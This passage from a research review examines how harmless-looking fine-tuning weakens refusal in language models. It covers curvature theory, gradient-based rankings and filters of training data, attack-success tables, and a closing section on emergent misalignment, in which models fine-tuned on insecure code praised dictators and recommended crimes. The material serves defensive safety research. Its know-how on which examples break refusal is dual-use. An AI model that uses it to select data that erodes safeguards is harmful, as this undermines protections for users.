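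If the initial gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions, the weights drift along them from the first step. This drift grows in proportion to training time $t$, and the damage grows as $t^2$. The spillover bound of Awasthi and colleagues also relies on this kind of overlap. The new part of the theory concerns runs that start with almost no overlap.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues give three properties that together make up what they call the Alignment Instability Condition. A few directions must hold nearly all of the sensitivity (low-rank sensitivity). The first fine-tuning gradient must have almost no component along those directions (initial orthogonality). And the fine-tuning loss must curve in such a way that following the gradient turns it toward them (curvature coupling). With $g$ and $H$ for the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss,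 and $P$ for the projection onto the sensitive directions, the last property is

$$\|F^{1/2}P\,Hg\|\ge\gamma$$

for some positive $\gamma$.

The product $Hg$ appears because it is the acceleration of the training path. With very small steps, gradient descent moves the weights at velocity $-g$. That movement changes the gradient at a rate of $-Hg$, so the velocity changes at a rate of $+Hg$. To second order, the path is

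$$\theta(t)-\theta_0=-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg+O(t^3)$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. The first term has almost no sensitive component, so the drift comes from the second term and grows as $t^2$. Damage depends on the square of the drift and so grows as $t^4$.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, and only the second affects safety, with a Fisher value of 50. The fine-tuning gradient and Hessian are

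$$g=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0.2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Hg=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

A first-order forecast predicts that the second weight will not move. At second order, it moves by about $0.1t^2$, which causes damage of $\tfrac12\times50\times(0.1t^2)^2=0.25t^4$, so training for twice as long multiplies the damage by 16.

If the fine-tuning loss is exactly quadratic, the path has an exact solution, and it shows how long this rule lasts:

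| Training time $t$ | Drift, $0.1t^2$ | Exact drift | Damage, $0.25t^4$ | Damage from exact drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.000025 | 0.000022 |
| 0.2 | 0.0040 | 0.0035 | 0.00040 | 0.00031 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.25 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 4.0 | 0.36 |

Doubling the training time from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the exact damage by 14, but doubling it from 1 to 2 multiplies it by only 5. The damage levels off at about 1.1 as training reaches its minimum. The fourth power describes only the early growth of the damage, so extrapolating it to a whole fine-tune would greatly overstate the damage.

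### What the theorem leaves open

The proof has a gap even at the start of training. The quadratic formula for damage has an error that can grow as $t^3$, because the weights as a whole move a distance proportional to $t$. The theorem is supposed to guarantee damage that grows as $t^4$, but $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so the error could cancel that damage.

A small change to the example shows that the three conditions alone don't guarantee fourth-power damage. Let $w$ and $s$ be the changes in the first and second weights, and suppose the damage is $25(s-0.1w^2)^2$ instead of $25s^2$. The Fisher matrix at the starting weights is the same, all three conditions still hold, and the weights follow the same path. Along that path, $w$ is about $-t$ and $s$ is about $0.1t^2$, so the two terms nearly cancel and the damage grows only as about $0.03t^6$. The sensitive direction turns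 at the same rate as the path, and the two stay at right angles. An appendix to the theory covers sensitive directions that turn, but only if the curvature coupling is strong enough to outweigh the turning.

The theory also assumes that the safety-trained model already answers safety prompts ideally, so any change counts as harm, even a refusal in different words. It therefore cannot explain cases like Qwen-3-4b, which became safer after training on maths. In a model with room for improvement, safety has a nonzero slope. If that slope were 0.1 along the second weight, the drift of $0.1t^2$ would raise or lower safety by $0.01t^2$. This change is larger than $0.25t^4$ until $t$ reaches 0.2. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption in an appendix, but it is simply that the damage is at least the Fisher term minus a small error.

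Adam creates another difficulty because the theory describes plain gradient descent. Suppose the gradient in the example were $(1, 0.001)$, which is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive direction. Adam's first step would still move both weights the same distance. With a learning rate of 0.1, that step alone would cause damage of 0.25, even if curvature did not bend training toward the sensitive weight.

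### What the experiments measured

To test the theory, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful answers:

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
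| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries (SAMSum) | 1.10 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| Maths (GSM8K), 100 random examples | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 3.42 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 1.18 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 3.86 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.89 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 3.98 |

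Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but LoRA training on dialogue summaries or maths left Llama's score essentially unchanged.

They first checked whether sensitivity was low-rank. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and found that a few directions dominated the resulting Fisher matrix. Some of this concentration was inevitable, because a Fisher matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

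They then scored each fine-tune by how far its update reached into the sensitive directions. With $R$ for the random projection and $\operatorname{vec}(\Delta W)$ for the update to a weight matrix written as one long list, the overlap score is

$$\text{OS}=\big(R\operatorname{vec}(\Delta W)\big)^\top F\,\big(R\operatorname{vec}(\Delta W)\big)$$

Under full fine-tuning, the harmful and bad-advice datasets had clearly higher scores than the benign ones. The selected Alpaca examples did not stand out, even though they raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which would make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. They also suggest LoRA may need a second-order analysis of the training path, but this is less convincing, because the finished update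 already includes any bending.

Because the overlap score uses the finished update, it is also an after-the-fact explanation. A developer can use it as a warning before any safety testing, but only once fine-tuning is over. Replacing the update with the initial gradient would give a forecast before fine-tuning, but under initial orthogonality that forecast would be close to zero. A forecast suited to this theory would need $Hg$.

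Springer and colleagues call second-order analysis of this kind computationally prohibitive, although they also recommend estimating $\gamma$ before training. The full Hessian is indeed out of reach, but its product with one vector takes only two gradients:

$$Hg\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta_0+hg)-\nabla L(\theta_0)}{h}$$

In the two-weight example, with $h=0.01$, the gradient changes from $(1,0)$ to $(1.01,0.002)$. Dividing the change by $h$ gives $(1,0.2)$, which is correct. The experiments compared finished models. They did not measure this quantity or track safety during training, so they did not test curvature coupling or the fourth power.

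### Other evidence about curvature

Hessian products are practical on real models, but they may not forecast well. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, studied nine models with up to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model for one step on one task and one step on another, and measured how much the order mattered. Hessian products predicted the difference almost perfectly (a median ratio of 1.002) when the prediction and the measurement used the same examples. In a separate test, curvature estimated from one sample of data failed to predict effects on another. An estimate of $\gamma$ from a few batches could fail in the same way. The main directions of a task's gradients also rotated within 16 to 80 training steps, which supports the warning that protection based only on the starting weights can become outdated.

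The link from movement to damage is better supported than the link from curvature to movement. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues compared the Fisher formula's predictions with the actual loss of alignment in Llama-3-8B across 30 tasks and report an $R^2$ of 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit. The formula takes the update as given, so this result does not test the link from curvature to movement. They also derive a law in which damage grows with the square of the number of successive adaptation steps. This need not conflict with fourth-power growth within one run, since equal displacements in the same direction would add up to a total proportional to the number of steps.

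Two further studies show that curvature affects forgetting, though neither measured refusal. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) pretrained small models with a method that favours flat regions of the loss. After fine-tuning on code to the same loss, a 60-million-parameter model pretrained this way had forgotten 80% less than one pretrained normally. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* tracked Pythia-70M as further training on pretraining data erased what it had learned from fine-tuning. The second-order (curvature) part of each step's effect mattered more when the fine-tuning data was more concentrated, and it could erase the fine-tuned behaviour even when the pretraining and fine-tuning gradients did not conflict.

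Both results concern the curvature of the loss for the behaviour being forgotten, which determines how much a given change in the weights harms that behaviour. The bending in Springer and colleagues' theory comes from the curvature of the new task's loss, and a model could have either kind of curvature without the other.

### An account in which sensitivity itself changes

*When Safety Routing Breaks* gives curvature a different role. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on 10,000 examples, which reduced its attack success rate to zero. Training it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 59.6%. At each stage, they measured the largest Fisher value for refusals in each weight matrix.

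Safety training lowered these values about a hundredfold in most layers. The harmless examples lowered them further in the middle layers but raised them in the last few, by 11.2 times in the final layer's output projection. In a model trained on science questions, the same kind of harmless data raised the corresponding value for that task by only 1.2 times. The researchers conclude that safety training leaves refusal in a flat region but dependent on a narrow route to the output, which fine-tuning disrupts.

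The hundredfold flattening may largely reflect how well the model had learned the test refusals, which came from its own safety-training set. Like Springer and colleagues, the researchers used the empirical Fisher matrix, which takes its answers from a dataset instead of sampling them from the model. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) warns that this can be a poor approximation to the true Fisher matrix. For example, if a model is choosing between a refusal token and one other token, and the probability of refusal rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the empirical Fisher value for the refusal's logit falls a hundredfold, from $0.1^2$ to $0.01^2$. The true value, $p(1-p)$, falls only about ninefold.

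The later rise could likewise be a sign that the refusals had become less probable. That would not easily explain why the middle layers changed in the opposite direction, so the pattern across layers may still be informative. But the researchers measured this pattern after refusal had collapsed. High sensitivity at that point makes refusal vulnerable to further training but cannot explain the earlier damage.

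They also tested the final layer by copying its activation from the safe model into the damaged one, just before the first word of the answer. This restored 96.9% of the difference between the scores for refusing and complying. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after that activation, so copying it was bound to restore most of the difference, wherever the damage began. A failure visible at the output can start much earlier. Lee and colleagues found this in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* when they restored refusal from layer 18 of 32, though their models were trained on harmful data.

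Refusal was easy to recover. Ten safety examples returned attack success to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. Without retraining, starting each answer with a stock apology cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1%. The apology's effect is weak evidence that safety training survived inside the model, because Qi and colleagues found that refusal openings also made base models safe. The quick recovery with retraining also fits Springer and colleagues' account, since a small movement back along a highly sensitive direction could undo a lot of damage.

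The method of fine-tuning made a large difference. ASAM, in the table below, is a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge:

| Llama-3.1-8B after extra safety training | Attack success, 100 / 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 / 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 59.6% / 67.6% | 47.2% / 27.6% |
| ASAM | 42.1% / 49.4% | 53.2% / 35.8% |
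| LoRA | 11.0% / 31.2% | 65.3% / 63.2% |

The model scored 63.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before this fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered that score by about 16 points, which makes the damage look less specific to safety than the science-question comparison suggests. LoRA may have preserved refusal by limiting sharpness, as the researchers propose, or by changing the model less.

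Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, report an apparently contradictory result. They varied Llama-3-8B's weights along two directions and mapped the loss on harmful content before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed the pattern of curvature by only 1.46%, compared with 20.37% for general instructions. However, their measure is based on a correlation, so it doesn't detect changes of scale. If fine-tuning made every part of the map eleven times as curved, the measured difference would be zero.

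### Measurements that would separate the accounts

In both main accounts, refusal depends on a few directions, but the accounts differ on when those directions are sensitive. Springer and colleagues' account requires high sensitivity at the safety-trained weights, so that a small drift does a lot of damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that sensitivity is low there and rises near the output during fine-tuning. If the Fisher value in the two-weight example were 0.5 instead of 50, the predicted damage would be a hundred times smaller, and bending alone would poorly explain a rapid collapse.

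A useful experiment would save the model after every step of a harmless fine-tune and measure its KL divergence from the original on new harmful prompts. The early steps matter most. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, full fine-tuning on 100 examples took only 25 steps, and in a model whose safety training used DPO, attack success was already 67.0% by then, compared with 67.9% after training on 5,000 examples. With plain gradient descent and a small, constant learning rate, the accounts predict different results:

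| Measurement | Initial overlap | Bending path | Changing sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift along the original sensitive directions | Grows as $t$ | Grows as $t^2$ | No fixed rule |
| Early growth of the KL divergence | $t^2$ | $t^4$ | No fixed rule |
| Damage predicted from the original Fisher matrix | Close to actual | Close to actual | Too low |
| Fisher values in the last layers | No rise needed | No rise needed | Rise before refusal fails |

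The Fisher values should be computed from answers sampled from the model itself. With a fixed set of refusals, a change in how well the model predicts them could be mistaken for a change in sensitivity. Comparing the observed drift with $\tfrac{t^2}{2}PHg$, computed beforehand from separate data, would also test whether the bending can be predicted.

Attack success rates can't replace the KL divergence in this test, because a steady decline in the logit for refusal can look like a late collapse. If the logit falls by 1 in each period, a refusal rate of 99% drops to 97%, 93%, 83%, 64% and then 40%, even though the path has no curvature.

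Repeating the experiment with several harmless datasets would test another explanation. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that fine-tuned models revert along a persistent direction set early in their training. If so, unrelated datasets should push the weights in a common direction. The bending term $Hg$ depends on the new task's gradient and curvature, so there is no general reason to expect it to do the same.

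## Which ordinary training examples weaken refusal

Some harmless-looking training examples weaken refusal far more than others. Content filters struggle to find them because the text contains nothing objectionable. An example's gradient shows how training on it would change the weights, so researchers have used gradients to rank examples by risk, then fine-tuned models on the ranked data to test the ranking.

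### Comparing each example with harmful and safe answers

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, started with ten harmful requests and paired each one with a harmful answer and with safe ones. They averaged the gradients of the loss over the harmful pairs to get $g_{\text{harm}}$ and over the safe pairs to get $g_{\text{safe}}$. The score of a training example $z$ with gradient $g(z)$ is

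$$\text{score}(z)=g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}-g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

The first-order formula implies that a small training step on $z$ raises the log-probability of the harmful answers in proportion to the first term and that of the safe answers in proportion to the second. The score therefore predicts how much the step raises the log-probability of harmful answers relative to safe ones.

Both terms are necessary. Suppose one example has inner products of 5 with the harmful gradient and 5 with the safe one, and another has 1 and −2. The harmful term alone ranks the first example higher, although training on it leaves the balance between harmful and safe answers unchanged. Subtracting the safe term gives scores of 0 and 3, so the second example ranks higher. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca by similarity to harmful answers alone, the lowest-ranked examples did slightly more damage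 than the highest-ranked ones (53.1% attack success against 46.6%).

Luxi He and colleagues computed the gradients over only the first ten tokens of each answer, because the opening usually shows whether a model is refusing. Qi and colleagues found that much of the damage from fine-tuning comes from changes to the first five tokens, which supports this choice. He and colleagues also scaled every gradient to length one, because the raw scores favoured short answers.

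To test the ranking, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on groups of 100 examples and gave it 520 harmful requests. The attack success rates, averaged over five runs, were:

| Training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with the lowest gradient scores | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| 100 chosen at random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 with the highest gradient scores | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 closest to harmful examples in the model's activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
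| Full dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The highest-scoring Alpaca examples weakened refusal about as much as 100 openly harmful ones (65.8%). The bottom of the ranking was less reliable. In Dolly, the lowest-scoring examples weakened refusal more than random ones, although results varied a lot between runs.

Comparing activations takes less compute than comparing gradients and worked slightly better on Alpaca, but it ranked groups of GSM8K maths problems in the wrong order. Fine-tuning on the group it ranked safest led to an attack success rate of 47.3%, compared with 18.3% for the group it ranked most dangerous. Gradient scores put the groups in the right order, with 53.4% for the group ranked most dangerous and 19.4% for the group ranked safest. Training on these two groups raised maths accuracy from 18.4% to 21.0% and 19.2% respectively, a difference small enough to be chance.

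Many of the high-scoring examples were lists or maths questions. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples of either type also weakened refusal more than fine-tuning on ordinary random groups, with attack success rates of 39.4% for lists and 56.3% for maths. Format seems to matter, because changing only the layout of randomly chosen answers raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. He et al. suggest that some formats teach a model to begin its answers with something other than a refusal.

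The selected examples also weakened refusal in models that were not used to select them. Llama-3-8B reached 43.3% attack success after training on the high-scoring Alpaca group, compared with 25.9% for random examples. For Gemma-7B, the rates were 48.8% and 34.2%.

### Filtering almost a million examples

These experiments show that a hundred selected examples can weaken refusal on their own. A developer cleaning a dataset also needs to know whether removing such examples helps when the rest of the data stays. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested this for abstention and found that deleting 2.5% of the data had unstable effects.

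In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues tried deleting much more data from Tulu 3, a public dataset of 939,343 examples for turning pretrained models into assistants. All six authors are affiliated with DatologyAI, a data-curation company with a commercial interest in showing that filtering works. They have released the filtered dataset, so others can check the result.

Their method, SimpleLoRIF, makes the low-rank gradient method LoRIF cheaper. It drops the correction for curvature and computes gradients only in the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the network. It stores each layer's compressed gradient as two short lists, $u$ and $v$, and compares a training example $z$ with an unsafe answer $q$ by

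$$s(z,q)=\sum_{\ell}\big(u_\ell(z)\cdot u_\ell(q)\big)\big(v_\ell(z)\cdot v_\ell(q)\big)$$

where $\ell$ runs over the selected layers. This is the plain inner product of the two compressed gradients, as in TracIn with a single snapshot. Unlike He and colleagues, Reddy's team used the whole answer. With gradients from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, processing the full dataset took 61 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

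The team chose four blocks by testing how well gradient similarity predicted which maths problems a model would solve only after training. The AUC was 0.684 with four blocks and 0.65 with two. The choice was therefore based on a test of ability, and even on that test gradient similarity was a moderate predictor.

Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, another public dataset, as the reference for the filter. They grouped these answers into clusters and scored each training example by its similarity to the nearest cluster's average. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% of Tulu 3 and called the rest SafeTulu.

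They compared SafeTulu with the full dataset and with three other versions that were also missing 20% of the examples. One lost random examples. Another lost those that a language-model judge, Qwen3-8B, rated least safe from their text. The third lost those that scored highest on He and colleagues' two-sided measure. The team trained four models on each version, three times each, and tested them with GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to append to a harmful request. The attack success rates were:

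| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random examples removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Judge's least safe removed | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Highest two-sided scores removed | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of up to 22%. This is the relative drop in the attack success rate on Qwen, which fell by 10.7 percentage points. On ActorBreaker, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, SafeTulu lowered the rate by 3.0 to 6.7 points.

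The gain did not come from refusing everything. On a test of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the refusal rate fell slightly for three models and rose from 49.5% to 51.1% for OLMo. Scores for maths, coding, medicine and general knowledge mostly stayed close to those from training on the full dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge rose from 29.3% to 31.6% and grade-school maths fell from 68.5% to 67.5%.

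The amount removed mattered a great deal. For Llama-3.2-1B, attack success under each filter was:

| Share of data removed | Gradient filter | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 35.0% | 36.3% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| 20% | 30.3% | 39.0% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 43.0% |

With 20% of the data removed, the gradient filter beat the judge by 8.7 points, but with each filter at its best setting the gap was 4.7 points. Removing 40% eliminated the benefit, perhaps because the filter had started to discard data that supports safety. The team couldn't predict this point from the scores, so they found the best amount to remove by training and attacking several models.

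SafeTulu is still good evidence that gradients can guide filtering, because it beat random removal on every model and the scores came from a separate, smaller model. Also testing the removal of the lowest-scoring 20% would have shown whether the ranking was informative among the examples ranked safest.

### What the filter removed

The gradient filter removed 7.9% of one maths subset (NuminaMath), 17.2% of another and 19.4% of a third, while the judge removed about the same share of each (15.4% to 15.6%).

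Within NuminaMath, the filter removed examples with a Python error at 1.71 times the subset's average rate. These examples often show code that fails on the first attempt and is then corrected. In another subset, the filter removed simple requests to write a Python function at 1.74 times the average rate, but removed problems involving calculus or differential equations at about half the average rate. It also tended to remove word problems with simple arithmetic and keep those that set up equations.

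Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance. They stress that this is only a pattern in the removed data. One test would be to remove only the examples with Python errors, retrain the model and measure attack success again. Short answers do not explain the whole pattern, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the 11 largest subsets.

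The filter also removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two subsets about harmful requests, even though such data includes refusals. This is probably a weakness of using a reference set that contains only unsafe answers. A refusal to help with a crime may have a similar gradient to an unsafe answer about the same crime because they share a subject.

Surprisingly, safety improved despite the removal of these refusals. They may have had little value. One was a single-sentence apology, while a comparable example that was kept also discussed a lawful alternative. Huang, Chen and Dong found that models trained on uniform refusals lose them faster, which would be consistent with this explanation, but one pair of examples is very weak evidence.

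These patterns don't give a simple rule about which subjects are risky. Maths was among the most damaging material in He and colleagues' experiments, yet the gradient filter kept more than 92% of NuminaMath.

### Ranking by the size of the gradient

A simpler score uses only the length of an example's gradient and ignores its direction. Bach and colleagues found that this score predicted damage to Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate was 2.1% before fine-tuning. It rose to 18.4% after training on the 3,000 Dolly examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after 3,000 random ones and 5.8% after 3,000 from the middle of the ranking.

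The large gradients came mostly from very short answers:

| Size of gradient | Average answer length | Average loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 201.7 tokens | 1.67 |
| Middle | 54.6 tokens | 2.33 |
| Large | 11.5 tokens | 5.23 |

In many of these examples, the task was to classify something or answer a factual question from a passage. A chat model usually writes a full reply, so a one-word answer produces a large error. Short answers also concentrate training on the first few tokens. If the loss is an average over an answer's tokens, the first five account for 43% of the weight in an 11.5-token answer but 2.5% in a 202-token one. Gradient size may therefore be a rough measure of how strongly an example changes the way answers begin.

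In a longer experiment, Bach and colleagues trained models on four datasets in turn and kept only the 20% of each batch with gradients closest to the median. For Qwen2.5-7B, attack success averaged 10.2% over training, compared with 31.1% for random selection and 36.7% for all the data. Choosing the smallest gradients instead reduced it to 8.4% but lowered task performance by 0.8 points. Capping the size of each training step barely helped (31.2%), which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than step size. However, this version selects examples as the model trains, so it is a filter and does not give an advance forecast.

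An example's self-influence is the inner product of its gradient with itself, which equals the gradient's squared length. In 2025, Guan and colleagues proposed a version that adjusts for answer length, and reported that training on unusual benign examples chosen this way severely weakened safety.

### Ranking by movement towards a dangerous model

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* uses the direction of an example's update and deliberately ignores its length. The researchers trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on safety data. The changes in weights gave them a danger direction $V_{\text{danger}}$ and a safety direction $V_{\text{safe}}$. They then computed the update $\Delta W_m(z)$ that one step on example $z$ would make to each weight matrix $m$, and scored it by

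$$\text{score}(z)=\sum_m \big[\cos(\Delta W_m(z),V_{\text{danger},m})-\cos(\Delta W_m(z),V_{\text{safe},m})\big]$$

To test the whole ranking and not just its top, they took five groups of 1,000 examples, from the highest scores to the lowest, and trained a separate model on each. They did the same for other scores, including one from a reward model that judges the safety of the text without using gradients. The attack success rates for Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly were:

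| Score used for ranking | Highest | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' gradient score | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Self-influence | 48.4% | 34.7% | 7.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Danger minus safety direction | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The researchers repeated the test on three models and two datasets, with two versions of the danger direction. Their score put all five groups in the right order in 10 of 12 cases. The gradient score from He and colleagues did so in one of six, and self-influence in none. A random ordering would be right once in 120 attempts on average, so the new score contains information about the middle of the ranking, not only its ends.

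This score needs more preparation than the others. The developer must train both a safe and a harmful copy of the model, then compute the example gradients at weights where safety is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. When the gradients were computed at less sensitive weights, attack success for the top group fell from 71.3% to 38.4%, and the groups were no longer in the right order. The starting weights are therefore not always the best place to measure an example's risk, even for a forecast made before training on that example.

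Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the average gap in attack success between the reward model's top and bottom groups was 43.8 points, compared with 49.9 for the danger and safety directions. Much of the risk was therefore detectable from the text alone, although the reward model ordered all five groups correctly in only one of the six cases.

### Estimating the harm of a single example

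The most direct definition of an example's harm is the safety that a model would regain if the example were missing. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, write this as

$$\text{harm}(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[S(\text{trained without }z)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[S(\text{trained with }z)\big]$$

where $S$ is a safety score and the averages are over randomness in training. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model for every example. They prove that, for small learning rates and bounded gradients, the harm is approximately

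$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\nabla L_z)\cdot\nabla S\,\big]+O(n\eta^2)$$

Here $\nabla L_z$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, $U$ is the transformation the optimiser applies to that gradient, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $n$ is the number of training steps. An example counts as harmful if its update would lower the safety score.

The main term is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$ and the error to $n\eta^2$, where $n$ is the number of steps, so the relative error can grow as $n\eta$. The average should also cover all the weights the model passes through during training, but to save time the practical version uses only the starting weights and a single harmful prompt.

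For $S$, the team used the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" at the first token of the reply. "I" often begins a refusal and "Sure" often begins a compliant answer. The difference is the log-odds between those two tokens, so it stays sensitive to changes even when a model is almost certain to refuse. It can miss changes that appear later in the answer.

GradShield first fine-tunes on all the data and tests the resulting model. If the model fails, the method removes the highest-scoring examples and trains again, adjusting the cutoff until the model passes tests of both safety and usefulness. Hu and colleagues report attack success rates below 6% with task performance preserved. However, they tested it on ordinary datasets with harmful examples mixed in. Separating harmful examples from ordinary ones is easier than ranking examples that are all harmless, so the results are weak evidence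 of how the method would perform on ordinary data alone.

Measuring how likely the starting model is to refuse the harmless training prompts takes less compute than a check that uses gradients. In *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuning did more damage when refusal was more likely, although this is a correlation from one model and one random seed.

### Why low-scoring examples can still do damage

*When Safety Routing Breaks* challenges the idea that a few examples cause most of the damage. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples at a time and concluded that high-ranked, random and low-ranked groups all broke safety to a comparable degree. They report these attack success rates for the random and low-ranked groups, but give none for the high-ranked one:

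| Model before fine-tuning | Random | Lowest by similarity to harmful data | Lowest by Guan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The low-ranked groups in the middle column did between 9 and 29 points less damage than random ones, so "comparable" is too strong a word there. But they were still far from safe. Before fine-tuning, the standard model's attack success rate was 6.2%, and the other two models' rates were zero.

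This looks very different from He and colleagues' result, in which the lowest-scoring Alpaca examples produced a rate of only 3.8%. Both teams trained all the weights on 100 examples with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, so those settings cannot explain the difference.

One likely reason is that the ranking, as *When Safety Routing Breaks* describes it, compares each example with harmful data only. He and colleagues had found that this one-sided score failed, with attack success of 53.1% for the lowest-ranked group, and added the safe answers to fix it. The new result therefore does not test the two-sided score.

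The studies also used different models and tests. Training on random examples raised attack success to 13.0% in Llama-2-7B-Chat but to 76.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Differences in the harmful prompts and the judge may explain part of that gap, since He and colleagues measured only 25.9% when they trained Llama-3-8B on random examples under the same settings.

Another possibility is that the training was harsh enough to damage the newer model regardless of the data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples cut the standard model's general knowledge score from 68.6% to 55.0%, while LoRA left it at 68.2%. Attack success was 75.4% after full fine-tuning and only 2.4% after LoRA. The training method changed the outcome much more than the choice of examples. First-order scores are also least accurate when the weights change a lot.

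Low-risk examples do seem to exist for this model under gentler training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* trained the same Llama model on groups of Alpaca examples with LoRA, and attack success ranged from 65.8% after training on the highest-scoring group to 0.4% after training on the lowest. The paper used ten times as many examples per group and a different score, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of LoRA.

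### What a ranking can forecast

The experiments support using gradients to predict which of two large groups of examples from the same dataset will weaken refusal more under the same training method. The predictions work best at the top of the ranking and when the score compares harmful behaviour with safe behaviour. They can also carry over to other models. When groups were ranked by scores from Qwen3-8B, they weakened refusal in Qwen3-32B in the predicted order, with attack success at 28.9% for the top group and 2.0% for the bottom one.

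A ranking does not predict the attack success rate, because that depends on how far training moves the weights, which a score for a single example leaves out. He et al. found that even their top-ranked maths examples did much less damage when training used larger batches. A low rank also does not guarantee that an example is safe, because a group of low-ranked examples can still share an effect that the score does not measure.

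The evidence for single examples is even weaker. These experiments trained on or removed at least 100 examples at a time, so errors in individual scores could cancel out. A developer who finds a suspicious example near the top of a ranking has reason to inspect it, but little basis for predicting the effect of removing it alone.

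## Predicting when narrow training spreads to unrelated behaviour

Weakened refusal matters only when somebody makes a harmful request. But some narrow fine-tunes make a model give harmful answers even to ordinary questions unrelated to its training data, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It is a demanding test for gradient methods because the training examples and the later misbehaviour share almost no vocabulary or subject matter.

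### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned aligned models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws the prompts had not asked for. In one example, the code copies a file and then lets every user of the computer alter it. The fine-tuned models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code.

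*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley's team used the same flawed code but changed the prompts to present it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so flawed code alone does not cause it.

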